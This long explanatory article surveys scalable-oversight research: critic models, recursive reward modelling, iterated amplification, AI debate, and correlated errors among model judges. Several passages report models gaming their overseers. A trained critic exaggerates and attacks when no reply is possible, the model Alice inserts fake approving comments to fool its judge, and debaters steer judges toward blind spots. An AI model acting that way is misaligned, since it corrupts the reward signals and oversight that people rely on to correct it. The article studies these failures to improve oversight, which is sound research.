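|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 60% | 80% |
| Good outputs flagged by mistake | 10% | 35% |
| Unflagged outputs that are wrong | 16% | 12% |
| Flags that are correct | 72% | 49% |

About half of the eager critic's flags are false alarms, which may teach evaluators to ignore the rest.

The benefit also depends on how carefully people check unflagged outputs. Suppose an evaluator working alone notices half of all errors and misses 15 of the 30. With the cautious critic, they confirm every correct flag, which leaves 12 errors. If they check the unflagged outputs as carefully as before and notice half of those errors, six remain. If they take the critic's silence as approval and stop checking, all 12 remain, only three fewer than they would have missed alone. All 12 also remain if they keep checking but miss exactly the errors that the critic missed.

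In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solved mathematical problems and judged its own answers. At first it marked only 4% of them as wrong. After training that also rewarded accurate self-criticism, it marked 21% as wrong, while the true share was 29%. Even if every flag was correct, about 10% of the unflagged answers (8 of every 79) were wrong.

Critic models are now part of everyday software development. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes a model that reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. It works much better when it can see the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. In her talk of the same name, she explains that asking GPT-5 for every possible issue finds more bugs but produces more false alarms than asking only for serious ones. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer are positive. This is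 good evidence that its comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, because developers can react only to the comments it makes.

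## Recursive reward modelling

Developers can only train a critic well if somebody can tell good critiques from bad ones. CriticGPT's contractors could do this because they had inserted bugs into the code themselves. For harder outputs, people may need help to judge the critiques too. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed building up that help in stages, a method they called recursive reward modelling:

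1. People train a first model, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. A reward model learns from their judgements, and A₁ trains against its scores.
2. A₁ helps people evaluate a second model, A₂, whose outputs they could not judge alone. It might summarise a large amount of data or solve a small part of the problem. People still give the verdicts, and a new reward model learns from them.
3. A₂ helps people evaluate A₃, and so on. Every model except the last has the task of helping to evaluate the next one.

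One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. A person judging it unaided would have to read a whole novel each time. Helper models could instead summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they should also be able to judge a model that does them. As the chain of helpers gets longer, people have to trust the helpers with more of the evaluation.

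### Is judging easier than doing?

The proposal assumes that, for many of the tasks people care about, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to the computer science problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take an impractically long time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it.

They acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. An evaluator can only judge a bare "yes" to "Is two months' notice enough?" by working out the answer. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. That would help with the lease if the explanation cited the amendment. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also read a model's reasoning, and it made them more confident in its wrong answers. Leike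 has continued to defend the assumption, and told 80,000 Hours in an interview that it holds for many tasks, including research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

The method also requires people to divide an evaluation into parts that are each easier than the whole and together cover everything important. If they leave something out, training may push the new model in an arbitrary direction on that point. Leike and colleagues presented the method as a research direction and said its success was not guaranteed.

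### The difference from iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a closely related method, iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. The next round uses copies of this improved model, so it can handle harder questions.

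Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a version of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. In iterated amplification, a person and copies of the model work together to produce an answer, which the model learns to imitate. Leike and colleagues' method has them judge the model's answers instead, and the model learns to write answers that score well.

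A model trained to imitate a team will tend to repeat the team's mistakes. Training on the team's approval instead may let the model find better answers than the team could have written, but it may also lead the model to wrong answers that the team fails to reject.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The question of where eight shuffles take an item can be split into two smaller ones, where four shuffles take it and where four more take it from there. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

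### Three checks on a flood wall

Suppose a model writes long engineering reports, and one of them concludes that a town's flood wall is high enough. The evaluator doesn't have time to go through the report, so developers first train three helpers on tasks that people can judge. The table shows what each helper learns to check and what it finds in this report.

| Helper | What it checks | Finding |
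|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whether a figure matches the cited document | The survey puts the top of the wall at 5.0 metres, and the river records put the worst flood at 4.2 metres, as the report says |
| Calculations | Whether the arithmetic is right | 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8 metres to spare |
| Inferences | Whether a conclusion follows from the stated figures | The rules require 0.5 metres to spare, so the wall is high enough |

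All three findings are right, but the conclusion is wrong. The survey gives the wall's height above sea level, while the river records give the water's height above a gauge's zero mark, which is 1.1 metres above sea level. The flood therefore reached 5.3 metres above sea level, and the same flood today would go over the wall.

The error is in how two correct figures relate to each other, and no helper was assigned to check that. An evaluator who took three clean results as approval of the whole report would miss the error. If developers then trained the report writer on such verdicts, it would learn to avoid misquoted figures and bad arithmetic, but the training would not penalize it for mixing up reference points.

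A fourth check would catch this mistake, but only if somebody thinks to include it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. They also suggest judging the division by later real-world outcomes, though this is a poor option for a flood wall.

### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the main early test of the recursive idea at OpenAI. The team wanted to train a model to summarise novels, but an evaluator needed more than 12 hours on average to read one.

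A simple program divided each book into an average of about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then combined the summaries 10 to 13 at a time into summaries of longer stretches, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level, and the researchers used this data for RLHF. Reading a book and summarising it took people over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

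For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

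Many of the book summaries read like lists of events, and the model often mixed up characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

They also give a real example of an error between the parts, from a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and wrote that it was a request for "her hand in marriage", but the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance.

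Evaluators compared each summary only with the text the model had summarised, which above the lowest level meant other summaries. A summary at the next level that repeated the marriage proposal would therefore have counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred evaluators to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as help. That would have been closer to what Leike and colleagues proposed, but it would have made the evaluators' task harder, and GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. The study is therefore better evidence about dividing up a task than about helping people evaluate one.

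Training on the higher levels was also disappointing. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. They found that evaluators agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor work at one level can make human judgements less reliable at the next.

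### Later work

Models can now process an entire novel at once, so the task no longer has to be divided this way, but checking a summary can still require reading the book. Later researchers have tested other forms of recursion. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique of a critique is easier than judging the critique itself, and reports supporting evidence from experiments with people and AI models.

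*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each model supervised a stronger one, which then supervised the next. The estimates cover four games and a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, which in chess would make the stronger player about a ten-to-one favourite. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, but only 9–14% in the other three, one of which involved hidden backdoors in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. The games set the overseer against an opponent, so the estimates may be too pessimistic for overseeing a model that only makes ordinary mistakes.

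For AI agents in commercial use, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or methods that reward individual reasoning steps.

### Twenty checks in a row

Suppose a verdict on a report depends on 20 checks, all of which must be right. If each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

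$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

For the whole evaluation to be right 95% of the time, each check would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. Debate is meant to avoid this problem by having the judge examine only the part the two sides dispute.

A success rate of 36% may still be better than an unaided evaluator could manage. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that their method needs the team to do only somewhat better than one copy of the model. In the shuffle problem, they found that accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, because an answer at one level required several right answers at the level below.

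Errors that compound across generations of models could be more serious, since each helper's mistakes affect the training of the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes grow or die out. They hoped developers could reduce them, for example by using several models together or training models to look for one another's mistakes.

Redundant checking can be very effective. Suppose a second checker, also right 95% of the time, repeats each of the 20 checks, and people correctly settle every disagreement. A mistake now goes uncorrected only if both checkers make it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.25% of checks, and all 20 results are right 95% of the time.

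Two models may not make independent errors, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. If both have the same error rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it simplifies to

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The table applies this to the invented example with *p* = 5%.

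| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Both wrong on one check | All 20 results right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 74% |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 36% |

The two middle correlations, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, in which classifiers used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families hardly reduced the number of shared mistakes. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with another type of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Shared mistakes depended on each model's accuracy as well as on how similar the two models were.

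Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

Shared errors can sometimes be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, this method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

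### Ten papers with one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute apply these concerns to a plan that resembles recursive reward modelling on a much larger scale. AI agents would research how to align the next generation of AI, and people would combine the results into an estimate of whether the new model is safe to use. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

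In one example, ten papers each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose, for illustration, that a favourable result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Starting from even odds, ten independent favourable results raise the odds that it isn't scheming to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten papers rely on the same untested assumption and would be right or wrong together, they count as only one result, and the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Each paper may describe its own evidence fairly, so a reviewer who read them one at a time could find nothing wrong.

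Shared errors do not always make an evaluation less reliable. If all 20 checks on a report must be right, the same number of errors spoils fewer reports when the errors occur together than when they are spread across many reports. Shared errors do more harm when people treat several results as separate confirmations of one conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. Agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and a whole field may rely on the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown.

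They also expect training on human approval to leave errors concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, as with the gardener's weeds. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one hypothetical example, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Dividing up the evaluation doesn't remove these difficulties. Some parts still require judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another, and experts may disagree. Somebody then has to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related in unknown ways. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including recursive reward modelling and debate, have no satisfactory way to do this. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and they accept that splitting a task is still useful if each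 part is easier to judge than the whole. How often this is true of alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

### The case for optimism

Leike gave several reasons for optimism earlier the same year in a blog post, *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that people don't have to evaluate a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. Human researchers should be able to read and understand what such a model does, because it would be working in their own field.

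Leike also argues that researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment without relying on anyone's general impression of a paper. Where judgement is unavoidable, they could have models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. Some judgements may remain too hard to automate, but they take up little of researchers' time, and automating the engineering would let people concentrate on them.

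These points are strongest for mistakes that a person would recognise when reading the work, or that vary between attempts. Replication is less useful against shared errors. Repeating the three checks on the flood wall would give the same results each time, but an engineer who measured the old high-water mark against the wall would find the mistake. A reader commenting on Leike's post similarly objects that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. The reader adds that small judgements occur throughout research, even in how a model writes code or chooses what to plot, so people can't pick out the few that need checking.

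Leike concedes that Anthropic spent much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight on hard tasks without clear criteria, but had made little progress on them. His best guess is that the tasks for which the company had trusted answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to make progress. An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer related results to combine. Researchers could also test agents on predicting groups of related events, and use the outcomes to check whether the agents had allowed for the connections between events. In another test, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and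 a second team would search for them with AI help. Researchers could then compare the second team's findings with the first team's list of errors to see which ones were missed.

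## Debate between models before a judge

In the flood-wall example, no helper had a reason to compare the two reference points. Debate gives a second model a reason to look for such mistakes, because it earns reward by persuading a judge that the first model is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version:

1. Two models read the same question, and each gives an answer.
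2. They take turns making short statements, which the opponent and the judge can both read.
3. The judge, who may know much less than either model, decides which one gave more true and useful information.
4. The winner gains as much reward as the loser loses, and training repeats this over many questions. The two debaters can be copies of one model.

Neither model has to defend an answer it considers false. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in their *Research update* on debate training that many people have heard of getting AIs to debate without realising that the original proposal is about training. After training, a developer can use the model's answers without any debate, so the main test of the method is whether those answers have improved.

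### Why a lie might be hard to defend

Suppose a debater claims that a company's 1,024 receipts add up to £80,000. The opponent disagrees, and the judge has time to check only one receipt. The first debater must state a total for each half of the pile. If the two totals add up to £80,000 and that figure is wrong, at least one of them must also be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong total, and the first debater must split it the same way. After ten splits, one receipt remains, and the judge compares it with the amount the first debater claimed for it.

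A debater who starts with a false total has to tell another lie at every level, and the judge catches it by checking the last receipt. If the starting total is true, the debater can split it truthfully every time, so the opponent has no false figure to challenge. The judge only has to check ten additions and one of the 1,024 receipts.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei stated this hope in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Their judge works in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For problems like the round trip through a network, the judge can check a solution supplied by one expert. With many turns of debate, it can supervise every problem in a much larger class, PSPACE, as the forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* explains.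 PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Debate can help a judge decide whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Examining every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but two debaters can play the game in front of the judge, who follows one line and sees who wins. If both play perfectly, the winner's claim is true.

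The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge is right about the final step. Neither assumption holds for real models and people, so the theorem shows what debate could achieve in principle, but not whether training will achieve it.

### What an opponent's silence shows

A tired evaluator who says nothing about "two months" may have missed the amendment or seen it and not bothered to comment. An opponent in a debate has a reason to mention it, so silence from an opponent is stronger evidence that an answer has no flaws. How much stronger depends on how good the opponent is at finding them.

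In the invented example below, 70% of answers are right, and everyone mistakenly objects to one in ten right answers. An opponent mentions every flaw it finds.

| Who says nothing | Flaws found | Found flaws mentioned | Chance that the answer is right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired evaluator | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Opponent no better at finding flaws | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| Opponent that finds most flaws | 90% | 100% | 95% |
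| Opponent that shares most of the first model's mistakes | 20% | 100% | 72% |

The motive to object raises the figure from 75% to 81%, and ability accounts for the rest of the rise to 95%. An opponent that shares the first model's mistakes is worse than the tired evaluator, no matter how strong its incentive to win. This is a serious concern when both debaters are copies of one model. If neither detects that the heights of the flood wall and the river are measured from different zero points, they can debate at length without raising the error.

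An opponent may also find a flaw but fail to explain it. A judge can easily check an objection like "Page 31 changes the notice period", but may not follow one that depends on an unfamiliar legal doctrine, and would then miss the error even though the opponent objected to it.

The table presents the opponent too favorably in one respect. In a zero-sum game, an opponent benefits from any objection that persuades the judge, including a false one. Suppose it objects to 90% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones. When it stayed silent, the answer would have a 96% chance of being right, but the opponent would be silent only 7% of the time. In the other 93% of cases, the judge would have to decide whether the objection is valid.

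Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues its side without an opponent. The consultant has no reason to mention evidence against that side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or a dishonest consultant is hiding it.

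### A flaw that neither side can find

In the example of the receipts, the opponent could add up each half and see which was wrong. Suppose instead that a debater supports a false claim with a proof of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither model can find it. The opponent has other good reasons to think the claim is false, but if it has to keep choosing a part of the proof to dispute, it can only guess, with about one chance in 1,000 of reaching the bad step. The judge will probably be looking at a correct step when the debate ends, and will rule for the false claim.

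The judge can't solve this by siding with an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because an opponent could say that about any long, correct proof. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It grew out of work at OpenAI in 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes that work. Because of this problem, later theory sets a stricter requirement than the original theorem did, that an honest debater should be able to win without much more computing power than a dishonest one.

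Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, respond by changing the opponent's role. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The estimator doesn't have to locate the flaw. For the false proof, it could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

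$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so the proof no longer establishes the claim. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, and it doesn't know which step is the bad one.

However, a correct proof of 1,000 steps could get the same 37% if the estimate for each step were too low by only a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. One way to do this is to support each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. With three pieces that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty source, the majority is still right only 90% of the time.

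A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that a prover could supply related evidence that the judge would have no way to distinguish from independent evidence. Its writer doesn't work on debate, and nobody who does had checked the argument. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't verify independence and list this as an open problem. The ten papers that share one untested assumption would cause the same problem here.

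### Steering the judge towards a blind spot

Debate spares the judge most of the checking, but it lets the debaters influence which question the judge decides. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that if the judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong.

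Suppose an argument rests on 20 small questions and the judge has a blind spot on 5% of such questions. If the debate ends at a random one, the judge is wrong 5% of the time. A dishonest debater who knows the blind spots and can choose the question needs only one of the 20 to fall in a blind spot, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Training on the judge's verdicts rewards whatever works on that judge, even if the debater knows nothing about psychology. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, notes that both the AI Security Institute's outline of a debate-based safety argument and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

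Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If five jurors each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong only 6% of the time. But if a debater finds a claim on which a shared bias gives each juror a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror.

Models on a jury seem to share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

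### Hidden stories

The first experiments with people tested reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with skilled human debaters, who could read and quote a story that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed. In consultancies, 52% of judges' mistakes involved failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. But stopping after one round was a factor in a quarter of judges' mistakes in debates, compared with 8% in consultancies.

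Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a story the judges could not see. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations, even though the story contained the evidence it needed.

When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with model judges in 2024, it consistently beat asking the judge directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Recchia and colleagues ran one-turn debates that hid nothing from the participants and found no clear effect on overall accuracy. Debate thus succeeded most clearly when debaters could show the judge evidence from a hidden text. That is useful for an evaluator without time to read a long document, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps people judge reasoning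 they find too difficult.

The choice of comparison can also make debate look good. In many of these studies, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong about half the time. A model that chooses its own answer, as in the open consultancy described earlier, would usually be right more often, so it would be harder for debate to beat.

### 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics

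In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words.

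The researchers recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. Each person chose the statement they believed, saw one debate or one consultancy, and chose again. About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to get questions about their regulation wrong too. In one condition, the second question was about a different part of the same topic.

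| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only the first of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Accuracy rose in all four debate conditions, though, and fell slightly with consultancy, which also made people more confident.

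The contrast with consultancy is less certain than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the two groups probably had about 92 and 80 members, and with groups that small, chance could easily produce the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%. The consultant also had to argue for an assigned statement, whether it was true or false, which favours debate in the way just described.

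People may have learned from the debates, but 42% of the judges in the first condition still chose the false statement afterwards. Their confidence gave some indication of who was right. Across the first condition and the group-discussion condition, 75% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct. These confident judgements made up just over a quarter of the total, so a developer who kept only them would discard most of the data and still accept many errors.

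Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had earlier compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), also considering people's prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement, although their participants started from a lower level.

### Models in the judge's seat

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to models. The table gives the results for six judges that were not told what to believe.

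| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The five larger models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title could suggest that people make better judges. The larger models' training data probably already included many of the facts, so the debates gave them less new information.

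Carro and colleagues created judges with false beliefs by instructing models to hold them. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the models to give up their beliefs for good reasons, and they acknowledge that these instructions conflict. The figures may therefore partly measure obedience to instructions.

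Juries helped human judges more than they helped models. Under majority voting, the share of correct group verdicts from human judges rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards.

With models as jurors, enlarging the jury from three to seven made no reliable difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In mixed juries the pattern reversed, with judges in the minority giving up right answers 18.7% of the time and correcting wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The researchers varied both the underlying models and their assigned personalities in the mixed juries, so it isn't clear which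 kind of variety helped. The results are at least consistent with Voudouris's warning about jurors who share a bias.

### When a critic improves the labels

A judge who provides rewards for training has to decide whether a model's answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well judges do this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The study avoided both weaknesses of the earlier comparisons by letting the judge see the whole problem and using open consultancy as the baseline.

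The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score on macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a poor macro-F1. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself and not just summarised what it had read.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, consultancy and debate |
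|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

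Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to read. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the five pairings can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds results from mathematics and describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The size of the benefit also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points.

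Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later rounds left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. So on these tasks debate worked much like a model-written critique, and the back-and-forth that the theory relies on added very little. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the judges' verdicts, so their results can't show whether the verdicts would stay reliable once a model had learned to exploit them.

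### Critics who learn to exaggerate

Wells and colleagues trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3-30B, by having them debate competition mathematics problems. One copy proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept the solution. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did with consultancy, but less than when training used the answer key.

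Meanwhile the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In debates with more turns, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct and then attacked it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a larger judge, but more slowly.

The solutions may have kept improving because training compares eight debates on the same problem and rewards the proposer for doing better than the average. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and only 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still earn more reward on average. The proposer can learn from such verdicts, but they are too unreliable to show whether a particular answer is right.

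The results come from a single run of each kind, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of their game, under which the critic spoke last and always gained when the solution was rejected, whether or not the solution was right.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training with fewer resources. They had a proposer write up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and kept the one the judge liked best. Without a critic, choosing from more solutions made the selected ones more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the best critiques brought small gains that were not statistically significant.

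### A judge that training wears down

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these training experiments, which was run at Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human evaluators of RLHF with a model. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged their solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The judge stayed fixed during training.

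In the version without debate, the model, nicknamed Alice, wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. If six votes were in favour, Alice received a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, a critic named Bob wrote a short critique before the judge voted. Bob received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. The researchers used the answer key to measure progress but not to calculate these rewards.

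| Source of the training reward | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference in peak accuracy is only two points, but the researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate, but without debate it fell while the reward kept rising. A developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so it helps a great deal if further training doesn't make the model worse.

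Alice learned to insert comments imitating the judge or an approving opponent into solutions it wrote without debate. These comments appeared in about 90% of such solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues found that tricks for persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, probably because the same trick works on almost any question.

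They also showed the judge two solutions at once and asked which was better, as in RLHF comparisons. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster this way, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Debate needed restrictions to work. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because their length impressed the judge. The researchers then penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The penalty kept the game balanced, but it also prevented Bob from explaining a subtle error at length when the judge might have needed a longer explanation.

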